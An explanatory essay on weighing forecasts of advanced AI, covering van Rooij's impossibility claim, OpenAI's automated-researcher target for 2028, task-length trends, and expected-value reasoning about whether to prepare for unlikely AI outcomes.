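In 2026, Iris van Rooij stated that training can never bring AI systems to human-level cognition. This is a clear dismissal, and "never" puts the probability at practically zero. Her claim concerns machines that learn to behave like people, so a machine that did science in some other way would not refute it. She offers a mechanism, her intractability theorem, which is far better than saying she can't imagine it. Her evidence is a proof, so its age matters little, but a fault in it should change her mind. Guerzhoy found one in what the proof assumes about the data. Until somebody repairs it, her argument doesn't justify "never", though people may still doubt human-like AI for other reasons.

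OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which the company repeated in 2026, has a date, but it is less clear what would count as meeting it. An "automated researcher" might only carry out projects that people choose, or it might choose them as well, and OpenAI could declare success by its own definition. The target also doesn't come with a probability. When Sam Altman announced it in October 2025, he said the company might totally fail to meet it.

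An automated researcher would depend on further progress in agents, and recent evidence supports two different forecasts. If the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that models complete half the time keeps doubling about every five months, it will reach about three working days by March 2028. Models have also finished week-long tasks in METR's new suite, and if that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about five months' work by then. Only the second trend makes an automated researcher plausible by that date. The first seems the better guide because it covers the work OpenAI wants to automate, unless using AI in research speeds up progress.

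AI companies have made many such promises, so outsiders can also judge this one by how earlier ones turned out. Todd's rule is that these promises can take up to three times as long as stated. Stretching that rule to this much longer promise would put the automated researcher between March 2028 and early 2033. OpenAI could make its target easier to assess by naming a test for outsiders to run, and a success rate for mid-2027 below which it would push the date back.

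### Acting on a low probability

Deciding that something is improbable doesn't settle whether to prepare for it. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that AI will take over most clerical work within five years. If that happened without warning, it would cost the country £20 billion, and a retraining scheme set up now would prevent a quarter of the loss. The expected saving is

$$0.05 \times 0.25 \times £20\text{ billion} = £250\text{ million}$$

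so the scheme is worth having if it costs less than that. Ministers can pay for it while saying, quite consistently, that they don't expect it to be needed. A critic who thinks the true figure is 1% should object to a scheme costing £100 million but not to one costing £10 million.

Preparing for advanced AI has drawbacks besides its financial cost. Salvaggio argues that one of the biggest risks of AGI comes from believing in it, because people who think superhuman machines are near will trust today's brittle ones with work they can't do. He also thinks that speculation draws attention away from known harms, such as bias in automated decisions. Fisher and Severini add that people who think a transformation is inevitable have a reason to race to be first. Decisions about preparing should account for these drawbacks, but some precautions avoid most of them. For example, testing an AI system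 before a hospital relies on it is useful whether the system turns out to be weak or dangerously capable.

The calculation can also go wrong when the probability is tiny. Anyone can make up a one-in-a-million chance and multiply it by a loss large enough to justify any expense. A low probability needs some support, such as a trend, a mechanism or a record of similar cases, before anyone bases a policy on it.

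Precaution applies to optimistic forecasts as well. A health minister who was 90% sure in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists should still have kept training them. If the forecast came true, the country would have wasted some training. But if the minister had stopped the training and the forecast was wrong, patients would have waited years for scans while new radiologists trained.
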